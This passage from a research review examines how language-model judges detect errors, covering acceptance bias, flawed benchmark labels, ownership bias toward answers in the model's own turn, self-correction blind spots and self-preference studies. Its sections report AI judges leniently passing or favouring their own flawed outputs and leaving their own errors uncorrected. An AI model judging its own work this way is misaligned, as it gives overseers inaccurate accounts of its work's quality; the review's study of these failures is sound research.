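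Models do catch some kinds of planted error, however. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks, and a majority vote of six model judges caught 87% of the faults. The benchmark's standard grader caught 91% overall but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A skipped check is visible in the record itself, unlike a wrong birthplace, which a detector can't recognize without knowing about the person.

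### How much of the failure is acceptance bias?

Kadotani and colleagues avoided the length problem by changing only one phrase per sentence. They took 26,803 sentences from a dataset based on Wikipedia, each stating a fact such as where someone was born or which company makes a car. The model under test paraphrased each sentence to make a true version, then replaced one key phrase in that version to make a false one. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that 99% of the labels were correct in each group. The same model then judged all the sentences without outside help.

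GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of its own false sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo caught 23.3%. When the models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict (chain of thought), those rates rose to 58.2% and 58.4%.

The paper reports precision, the share of flagged sentences that were really false, and the false alarm rate can be calculated from it. The test had equal numbers of true and false sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 21.9 of every 100 false sentences, and its precision of 85.1% means that it also flagged 3.8 of every 100 true ones. It therefore flagged 25.7 of every 200 sentences and called the other 87% or so clean, although half of all the sentences were false.

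The detection rates in the table below come from the paper. The other columns are calculated from its published figures using the formulas for d' and c given earlier.

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 3.8% | 1.0 | 1.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain of thought | 58.2% | 11.3% | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 3.5% | 1.1 | 1.27 |
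| GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought | 58.4% | 10.4% | 1.5 | 0.52 |

Kadotani and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning, which they say draws out knowledge stored in the model. The rise in d' supports them, but the fall in c matters more. If only GPT-3.5 Turbo's threshold had changed, from 1.27 to 0.50, its detection rate would have risen from 22% to about 50%. If only its discrimination had improved, the rate would have reached about 29%. So roughly three quarters or more of the gain came from the lower threshold for flagging.

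Even without reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo could separate true from false sentences better than its verdicts suggest. At a neutral threshold with the same d' of 1.0, it would have caught about 69% of the false sentences and wrongly flagged 31% of the true ones. Acceptance bias therefore explains much of the 21.9%. Its share is approximate because a single pair of rates isn't enough to test the equal-spread assumption behind the formulas.

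Reasoning may lower the threshold because the worked examples in the prompt divide a sentence into parts and check each in turn, which gives the model more chances to find something wrong. One true sentence, whose dates the researchers had not altered, stated that Dodge made its Nitro SUV from 2007 to the 2012 model year. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the sentence on the grounds that production ran from 2006 to 2011, perhaps because it confused model years with production dates.

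The model's knowledge also affected detection. Without reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 40% of false sentences about geography and companies, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. For people and entertainment it caught 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. Its d' was 1.8 for the first group of topics but only 0.4 for the second, where it could barely tell true sentences from false ones. It was also less inclined to flag sentences in the second group, with a c of 1.5 rather than 1.2, whereas a detector that treats unfamiliar claims as suspicious would be more inclined to flag them.

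With chain of thought, the detection rate rose to 80% for geography and companies and to 32% for people and entertainment. The published precision for people and entertainment, 26.7%, would mean that the model flagged about 88% of the true sentences there but only 32% of the false ones. This is odd enough to suggest a mistake in the analysis.

Kadotani and colleagues tested the role of knowledge in another way, using a subject's popularity as a stand-in for how much a model knows about it. For each sentence, they added up the Wikipedia page views of the two things it connects, such as a musician and a country, and then divided the sentences into 20 groups by that total. Detection rates tended to be higher in the more popular groups, with a rank correlation of 0.574. This fits the idea that knowledge helps, but a detection rate can also rise because a model flags more sentences overall, including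 correct ones, and the paper doesn't give false alarm rates for these groups.

Llama 3.1 70B did better than either OpenAI model, catching 52.4% of its false sentences without reasoning and 68.5% with it. It judged a smaller sample, and its published accuracy isn't consistent with equal numbers of true and false sentences, so its d' and c can't be calculated the same way.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the models were asked to make errors, so they might not make the same ones unprompted. To test this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers blanked out the key phrase and asked the model to fill the gap. Its wrong answers matched the planted error 3.17% of the time, compared with 0.775% by chance.

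The researchers take this as a sign that their false sentences reproduce real hallucinations. The match is about four times better than chance, but about 97% of the model's spontaneous errors still differed from the planted ones. A model filling the gap chooses something it finds likely, so it should find such errors harder to catch than arbitrary substitutions. The detection rate for its spontaneous errors could therefore be lower than 21.9%.

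### Errors that models made by themselves

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, collected errors that models made without being told to. Their test set, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, both now obsolete. The models had to write and solve a maths problem that met a list of requirements, check every part of a claim against some evidence, or answer factual questions, some of which contained a false premise. Fourteen academics and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the responses, and a second person verified each label.

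The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for these models, so about 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama's contained an error. *Mycelium* calls errors like these "semi-natural" because they are genuine but come from conditions chosen to produce more of them. Some of the errors are faulty reasoning or ignored instructions rather than hallucinations.

Twelve models then acted as detectors. The table gives detection rates for two of them, averaged over four versions of the prompt. The last column gives the rates for people, who checked small samples of GPT-4's responses.

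| Task | GPT-4 on its own errors | GPT-4 on Llama's errors | Claude 3 Opus on GPT-4's errors | Claude 3 Opus on Llama's errors | People on GPT-4's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 48.0% | 81.2% | 35.9% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| Checking claims | 6.8% | 25.8% | 38.6% | 32.6% | 95.5% |
| Factual questions | 11.5% | 45.2% | 26.4% | 13.3% | 86.4% |

When GPT-4 did flag one of its own responses, it was usually right, with a precision of 94.4% on maths problems, 100% on claims and 79.9% on factual questions. It made few false alarms but missed most of its errors, much like the OpenAI models in the experiment by Kadotani and colleagues. People caught most of the errors, so obscure errors or poor labels are unlikely to explain GPT-4's low detection rates.

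GPT-4 caught fewer of its own errors than of Llama's on all three tasks. Its mistakes on maths problems may just have been subtler, since Claude missed more of them too. But on the other two tasks Claude caught a larger share of GPT-4's errors than of Llama's, so those errors weren't harder for every detector. Because GPT-4 and Llama made different errors, this comparison can't show whether GPT-4 missed its own because it lacked knowledge or because it was lenient towards its own writing.

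When GPT-4 checked claims, Llama 2 70B caught 83.2% of its errors, twelve times the share GPT-4 caught itself. But 62.9% of all the responses contained an error, compared with 62.4% of those Llama 2 flagged. Llama 2 must therefore have flagged correct responses about as often as wrong ones, so its flags didn't help identify errors.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on average. Listing "error" as the first option instead of the second raised detection rates by 16% or 27%, depending on the rest of the wording. Asking the model to detect errors instead of asking whether the response was valid raised them by 17%. The effects varied widely, and the strong models hardly responded to either change, so the order of the options doesn't fully explain their leniency.

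Jain and colleagues studied natural errors in a setting closer to everyday use, in which most of the text is right. They used feedback that six models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. People labelled every piece of feedback as valid or invalid, which took about 200 hours for five of the six models. The paper's counts add up to 5,973 pieces of feedback, of which 453 (about 7.6%) were invalid. Most of the invalid pieces made incorrect suggestions, and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

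Fourteen models served as judges, including all six that had written the feedback. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, a corrected program and the test results, but not the right labels. The prompt had each judge use chain of thought, first finding the student's mistakes, then comparing the two programs, and only then judging each piece of feedback.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The prompt attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, which may have made it seem more trustworthy, though the prompt also warned that the feedback might be invalid. The researchers didn't test other wordings.

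Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It caught the most invalid feedback of any judge (53.5%) but also accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%). Its d' is about 1.07, almost the same as in the earlier worked example based on this study's rates, but its c is 0.45 instead of 1.21. Gemini therefore flagged more feedback as invalid than a judge at the top of the usual range, but was no better at telling valid from invalid feedback.

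A different threshold wouldn't have solved the whole problem. All fourteen judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, according to the paper's text (29% according to a caption). If their misses had been independent, with thirteen judges each catching 25% and Gemini catching 53.5%, all fourteen would have missed only about 1%. Some errors were evidently hard for every model, as one would expect if the judges shared gaps in knowledge or in their ability to follow a program.

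Lenient judges also hide much of the difference between good and bad models. People judged 95.4% of the feedback from Claude 3 Opus to be valid, but only 86.5% of GPT-4's. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback would accept about 95.0% and 93.2%, shrinking the gap from nearly nine points to less than two. Jain and colleagues then tried voting rules and a statistical correction for this problem.

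Models appear to lean less towards acceptance in some other settings. *SLMJury* (2026) examines small models that judge answers to maths and general reasoning problems. For the three best judges, about 60% to 65% of mistakes were wrong answers accepted, and the rest were right answers rejected. This share is hard to compare with the rates above because it depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

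### When the labels themselves are in doubt

A detector can look worse than it is if the labels don match its task. For example, a text with one planted error may contain others. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded whether an answer repeated a particular planted falsehood, while the judges had to flag any factual error. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, in which a judge had flagged an answer labelled as avoiding the planted falsehood. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, genuine error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

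Labels can also be too strict. In many tests of hallucination detectors, a model answers a set of questions, and a program or another model labels each answer by comparing it with a short reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "Paris, the capital of France", the extra words are true but the reference doesn't support them. The usual definition of hallucination covers both false and unsupported text, so a labeller that checks only for support from the reference would mark this correct answer as a hallucination.

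Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this choice matters. They collected 900 answers from three small models to 300 questions from three common test sets, and had a person label each answer for factual correctness. An answer could add true details, but "Paris, founded in 1887" counted as a hallucination because the date is wrong. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them.

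Seven model judges were then given the reference and labelled all 900 answers. One prompt told them to flag any claim that the reference didn't support. Another told them to flag only claims that contradicted the reference or were false in some specific detail, and said that a claim's absence from the reference didn't count as a contradiction. The person had found hallucinations in 401 answers and none in the other 499. Adding up the paper's error counts gives these rates for the two strongest judges.

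| Judge | Rule in the prompt | Hallucinations flagged (of 401) | Correct answers flagged (of 499) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | supported by the reference | 397 | 381 |
| GPT-5.4 | factually correct | 354 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | supported by the reference | 358 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | factually correct | 343 | 54 |

Under the first rule, GPT-5.4 flagged about three quarters of the correct answers. It did what the prompt told it to do, but its labels would be badly wrong for a test of factual accuracy. Claude seems to have applied the same instruction more loosely. A judge could therefore be a strong model and still not apply the rule the researchers intended.

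Two further checks suggest that the rule was the cause. Using another judge, GPT-5-mini, the researchers varied the rule separately from the prompt's length and structure, and only changing the rule made a detectable difference. When they removed the extra material from a set of answers and had them labelled again under the first rule, the false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Labels like GPT-5.4's can make a detector appear to have acceptance bias when it has none. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 401 answers that contain a factual error. GPT-5.4's labels under the first rule mark 778 answers as hallucinations, and the perfect detector would flag only 397 of those. Its measured detection rate would be 51%, and a reader might conclude that it accepts false text too readily. With GPT-5.4's labels under the second rule, the same detector's measured rate would be 82%.

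This problem can't explain the low detection rates in the experiments described earlier, because their labels didn't come from a model that compared answers with a short reference. Kadotani and colleagues planted the errors themselves, while Kamoi and colleagues and Jain and colleagues relied on people for the labels. The problem does affect many papers that propose new detectors. Valjakka and colleagues list several that counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference. When they tried a common measure of overlap, with the cut-off chosen on separate data, it mostly erred in the other direction, passing answers that a person had marked as false.

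Llama-3-8B, one of the smallest judges, flagged 73% of the hallucinations and 47% of the correct answers from the two other models under the first rule. Under the second rule, those figures fell to 34% and 4%. It had the reference answer both times, and it had passed a simple check that it could follow the second rule. Telling it not to flag true additions apparently also made it less likely to flag false claims.

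## Experiments that change who appears to have written the text

Kamoi and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of authorship because GPT-4 and Llama 2 made different errors. A better-controlled experiment keeps the text fixed and changes only who appears to have written it. The errors are then equally hard to spot in every condition, so any change in the model's verdict must come from the apparent authorship or from the way the prompt conveys it.

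Researchers can easily change who appears to have written a passage in a chat model's input. The model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or to the "assistant", meaning the model itself. Anyone who controls the markers can put any text in either turn. A researcher can also leave the markers unchanged and add a label such as "your own answer".

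### One answer, two speakers

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense moved answers between the assistant's turn and the user's. They tested a smaller and a larger version of each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on four-option questions from MMLU. In one prompt, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn gives an option, and the user asks about that answer. In the other, a single user message contains the question, the option and the request for a confidence rating. When the researchers asked for a rating in numbers or words, they also changed "your answer" in the first prompt to "the answer" in the second.

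The researchers measured confidence with P(True), with a percentage, and with a choice of seven verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. On average, the models were more confident when the option appeared in their own turn, by 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with verbal ratings. The researchers call this ownership bias. Its size varied widely between models, and with verbal ratings it ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama to 46 for the larger Qwen3.

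To see whether the extra confidence was justified, the researchers used expected calibration error (ECE). This measure sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 70% are right, and 50% confidence to another 40, of which 45% are right. Its ECE, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

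The table shows the average ECE of the six models. In the "tuned, no turns" column, the instruction-tuned versions received the question and answer as plain text, without chat markers.

| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, no turns | Tuned, answer in own turn | Tuned, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
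| Verbal rating | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Moving an answer from the user's turn to the model's turn raised ECE by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 for the three measures. The paper therefore recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This requires no retraining, and with verbal ratings it brought the tuned models' ECE below that of the base models.

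Instruction tuning harmed calibration more than the chat format did. In a separate test, the researchers took confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. Average expected calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without chat markers and 0.22 with them. OpenAI had already reported a similar loss of calibration for GPT-4. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points even though it worsened calibration.

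The main weakness of the ownership test is that many of the "own" answers weren't the model's own. The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, but a model would have picked at most one of them. Three quarters of the inserted answers were wrong, whereas in ordinary use the same models chose the right option on 58% to 83% of the questions.

Because so many of the answers are wrong, anything that lowers confidence tends to improve the calibration scores. A program that gave every option 25% confidence without reading the question would have an ECE of zero. The paper also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is again better, and the same program would score about 0.19. With answers in the user's turn, the tuned models averaged 0.21 with P(True), 0.35 with percentages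 and 0.18 with verbal ratings. So the gains from the remedy may come largely from a general drop in confidence, and they don't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The remedy could overshoot on answers that a model really gave. Suppose a model is right 83% of the time and reports 90% confidence. A drop of 16 points, to 74%, would take it from 7 points overconfident to 9 points underconfident. A developer who wants to catch more errors may still welcome the drop, but a stricter cut-off might have the same effect.

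Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran tests without answer options. These are closer to a real self-check because the paper describes the answers as self-generated. Average confidence in "own" answers was higher by 10 to 20 points on school maths problems, 8 to 11 on TruthfulQA and 8 to 20 on an open-ended version of MMLU. On the multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its "own" answers, by 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures. So ownership bias is not limited to small open models or to answers forced on the model.

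### Naming the author

A label can change who appears to have written a text without moving the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove any clues from writing style, they had each model pick 20 story ingredients from a shared list instead of writing. The list contained 200 single sentences, each describing an event, style, character or setting. The same ten models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the parts depended on one another and whether the story was worth telling.

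For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of sets that the judge had scored similarly when they were unlabeled. Each pair contained one set by that judge and one by another model. The researchers then showed the judge each set twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so one of the two labels was always false.

The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. Whether the judge had actually written the set changed the score by only 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from chance. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with the unlabelled test, six judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably changed only their scores for "own" sets, which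 they raised, and GPT-5.5 reliably changed only its scores for "other" sets, which it lowered. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but this means little because it had given nearly the same few scores to everything in the unlabelled test.

The published shifts for the ten judges average to a rise of about 0.15 for "own" sets and a fall of about 0.28 for "other" sets, so roughly two thirds of the gap came from judging "other" sets more harshly.

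The judges saw identical sets under both labels, so familiar wording can't have caused the label effect. Chae and colleagues speculate that the effect comes from marking a text as "self" or "other", either through a label or through a model recognizing its own work. The experiment doesn't test how a model represents this difference.

Originality and story quality have no right answer, so these scores can't show whether a label makes a detector miss more hallucinations. A second trial used 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Feasibility is probably the criterion closest to checking a claim against the facts, and the label made judges slightly stricter on it. These results therefore don't justify assuming that the label makes a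 model more lenient towards false statements.

### Code that the model really wrote

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. A model rated a patch in one of three settings: in a new conversation where the user supplied it, when asked in a follow-up question after writing it, or in the same turn as the patch itself.

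In new conversations, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the rating was requested in a follow-up question and 0.89 when it was given in the same turn. Assuming normally distributed ratings with equal variance and a neutral threshold, the share of failing patches that a model would miss rises from about 5% to 16% and 19%, respectively. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. The models were therefore worse at telling the two apart when they appeared to have written the patches, and a stricter threshold can't fully correct this.

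The effect mostly depended on which model actually wrote the code. When the researchers put another model's patch in the assistant's turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-checking system on a fixed set of code the system didn't write could therefore miss the problem.

This seems to conflict with the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found large gaps for options that the models wouldn't have chosen. One likely reason is the length of the text. A patch has many features that might show a model that it isn't the author, but the only clue to who wrote the letter "B" is the turn in which it appears. Khullar and colleagues also found weaker and less consistent effects on question answering, where they mostly used text that the judging model hadn't written.

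Khullar and colleagues also report that telling a model who wrote the text has little effect. When a user supplied insecure code and the prompt attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, a model's average risk rating typically varied by no more than 0.5 points out of 10. This is compatible with the label study, in which Chae and colleagues found shifts of 0.43 on a seven-point scale and 0.20 on a ten-point one. Chae and colleagues ran enough trials to detect effects that Khullar and colleagues would count as small.

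### Errors that a model leaves standing

A model may also fail to correct an error when nobody asks it to check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn and let the model continue. A model corrected a user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own turn gave 3 as the answer, it ended the turn without correcting it.

The test had 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with planted mistakes in the reasoning, and 448 harder solutions containing errors that language models had made. Tsui compared how often a model still reached the right final answer in the two settings:

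blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own turn) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

Fourteen open models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer had an average blind spot of 64.5%. For example, a model with a blind spot of that size might recover from 80% of errors that appear to be the user's, but would then recover from only 28.4% of errors that appear to be its own. Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, since the models could fix many of the same errors when they appeared to come from a user.

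But the two settings differ in more than authorship. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, and a reply to a false claim naturally corrects it, whereas a model that has just given its own answer would normally stop, with nothing prompting it to correct an error. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker from the position in the conversation and limits the claims to "conversational role". The 64.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would miss its own error if someone asked it to look for one.

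Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared to come from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and any second attempt might have fixed some of those. This fits the earlier finding that models correct only a minority of errors in a fresh context. Models may lack the knowledge to spot the rest, whoever appears to have made them.

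Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Although the test problems were mathematical, more than 98% of the training examples came from other subjects, so the training probably taught the model a habit of correcting errors rather than more maths.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, but a model that corrects itself while working out an answer may still judge the finished answer too leniently. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before rating the security risk of its own code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

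### Why a model might favour its own turn

**Training.** Developers usually train chat models on polished answers, which include very few examples of an assistant taking back what it said. In five common training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example in two large sets of reasoning text contained 30 and 170. The retraining result supports this explanation for uncorrected errors. It is weaker evidence about confidence ratings, because Tsui didn't ask for any.

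**Consistency with the preceding text.** A language model continues text plausibly, and a speaker who has just given an answer will usually claim to be confident in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly propose that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. This inference is partly sound in real use, because a model tends to give the answers to which it assigns the highest probability. It fails in their experiment because the researchers chose the answers.

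*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler versions of this idea. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model, and chose again. The second prompt either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 21 points, although it gave the model no new information.

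Copying doesn't explain the effect. On an easy task about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with a wrong one, and the model switched away from it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left the first answer unchanged. The effect also doesn't seem to come from text in the prompt outweighing knowledge from training, since it was about as large when the cities were fictitious and the prompt listed all their latitudes.

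The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. The presence of an answer in the text is therefore not enough to produce the effect. But a model that keeps each speaker consistent would behave the same way, since speakers aren't expected to defend someone else's answer.

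**Attitudes to users.** Deference to users can't produce ownership bias, because it would raise confidence in the user's answers. Distrust of users could, if training has taught models to look for mistakes in what users assert. The ECE table gives some support for this. When there were no chat turns, so that the answer belonged to nobody in particular, the tuned models' ECE was much closer to the figure for their own turn than to the figure for the user's. Depending on the measure, 67% to 84% of the gap between those two figures lies between the no-turn figure and the user's. The comparison is rough, since tuned models rarely see text without turns and ECE isn't the same as confidence. The label study is also consistent with distrust, since it found a larger shift for other models' work.

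Distrust can't be the whole explanation. The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues compared showing the model its own answer with hiding it, rather than with showing a user's answer, and the model was still more confident when it saw its own. Gemma also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. Such advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as the advice's stated reliability justified, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. A model can therefore be both too attached to its own answer and too quick to lose confidence when contradicted.

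An experiment to separate the explanations would take right and wrong answers that the model actually gave and ask about them in the same words, whether the answer appeared in the model's own turn, in the user's turn, or as a third party's report. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) already includes prompts that attribute an answer to the user, a friend, or a professor who teaches the subject. A further condition would use a written dialogue in which another character gives the answer and then rates it. The researchers would repeat the experiment on versions of one model saved before and after each stage of its training.

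| Explanation | Before chat training | Answer from a third party | Character rating its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to stand by answers | little or no bias | less confidence than in the model's own | no special increase |
| Consistency of each speaker | bias already present | less confidence than in the model's own | high confidence |
| Distrust of users | little or no bias | about as much confidence as in the model's own | no special increase |

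More than one explanation may be right. If so, the sizes of these differences would show how much each contributes. The researchers should also collect yes-or-no verdicts and report the detection and false alarm rates, because a fall in confidence from 95% to 80% would not change the results of a detector that flags only answers below 50%.

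## Do models favour their own text and text from similar models?

Ownership bias depends on cues about who wrote a text, but judges often see only one or two unsigned texts and must go by the content. Self-preference means that a model rates its own text higher than the text's quality warrants. The usual test is to have a model choose between its own answer and someone else's.

### Early findings

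Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and asked which was better and, in a separate question, which it had written. They asked each question twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results because the order often changed the answer. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences after the swap, and even GPT-4 reversed 25%.

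The test for self-preference needed no human ratings. If two models judge by the same standard of quality, the rates at which each picks its own summary over the other's should add up to 100%, but they added up to more. This could be favouritism, but it could also mean that each model writes and judges by its own standard of quality.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. They found that self-preference correlated with self-recognition. When they swapped the author labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference on one collection but showed no clear change on the other.

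A judge may not need to recognise its own writing to favour it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour any text they find predictable, meaning text with low perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to minus the average log-probability per token. If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If both probabilities were 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model because it wrote the text by picking tokens it found probable.

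The researchers used pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. Most of the open models they tested picked the answer with lower perplexity more often than people did, and for most it made little difference whether the judge had written either answer. This suggests that the models favour text because it is familiar, rather than because they wrote it. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they couldn't test this explanation on the judge with the largest bias of the eight.

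When people preferred GPT-4's own answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap suggests that GPT-4 favours its own text, but a judge that had only learned that answers in a certain style are usually better would show a similar gap, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs.

### Better answers, or a judge out of its depth?

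A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To allow for this, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtracted the verdicts of a panel of three other models:

DBG score = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer − share where the panel picks that answer

Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of pairs. Llama picked Qwen's answers in 50.0% of pairs, and the panel picked them in 54.5%. Compared with the panel, Qwen if anything slightly underrated its own answers. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with people on only 74 of 100 pairs.

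Larger models showed less bias by this measure. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. But the smallest model's score may not reflect any favouritism. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time, so if the panel prefers that answer in only 8% of pairs, random choice alone gives a score of 42.

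Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this problem affects the whole literature. A model can show undeserved self-preference only on questions where its own answer was worse, and those are the questions it is least able to judge. They compare the model to a student who can't solve an exam problem and so guesses when the same problem is multiple choice.

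Their remedy, the evaluator quality baseline, works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge gave a wrong answer and a reference model gave a right one.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find another model that also got the question wrong, and put its answer in place of the judge's. The reference answer stays the same.
4. Record the probability that the judge votes for this other wrong answer, averaging over several models if more than one got the question wrong.
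5. Subtract the second probability from the first, average over all the questions, and test whether the result is reliably above zero.

If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, only five percentage points count as self-preference. The other 45 are errors the judge would make regardless of who wrote the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, making 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests that Chen and colleagues also used. A "worse" answer is one that a panel of other models ranked below the reference answer. The middle column is calculated from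 the other two.

| Qwen2.5 model | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model was in fact choosing at random. The largest was much better at rejecting worse answers, but it was about twice as likely to vote for a worse answer if it had written that answer itself. So within this family self-preference grew with size, the opposite of what the DBG scores suggest.

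The 89.6% figure can also mislead because it averages percentage reductions, and a model that voted for its own errors less often than for other models' errors counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Such cases offset models that still had considerable self-preference. On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still showed a significant effect, and Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference fell from 65.4 points to 23.3. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, the effect reversed. GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries a little under half the time, but for other models' worse summaries about 67% to 70% of the time. Those figures are based on only 59 and 104 cases, and GPT-5 decided which summary was worse.

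The preference that remains after the baseline comparison may not be favouritism either. A judge that got a question wrong may well rate its own wrong answer as correct, and it has less reason to accept a different wrong answer from another model. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar, though less precise, so agreement with the answer is probably not the whole explanation.

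### Equal answers and outside judges

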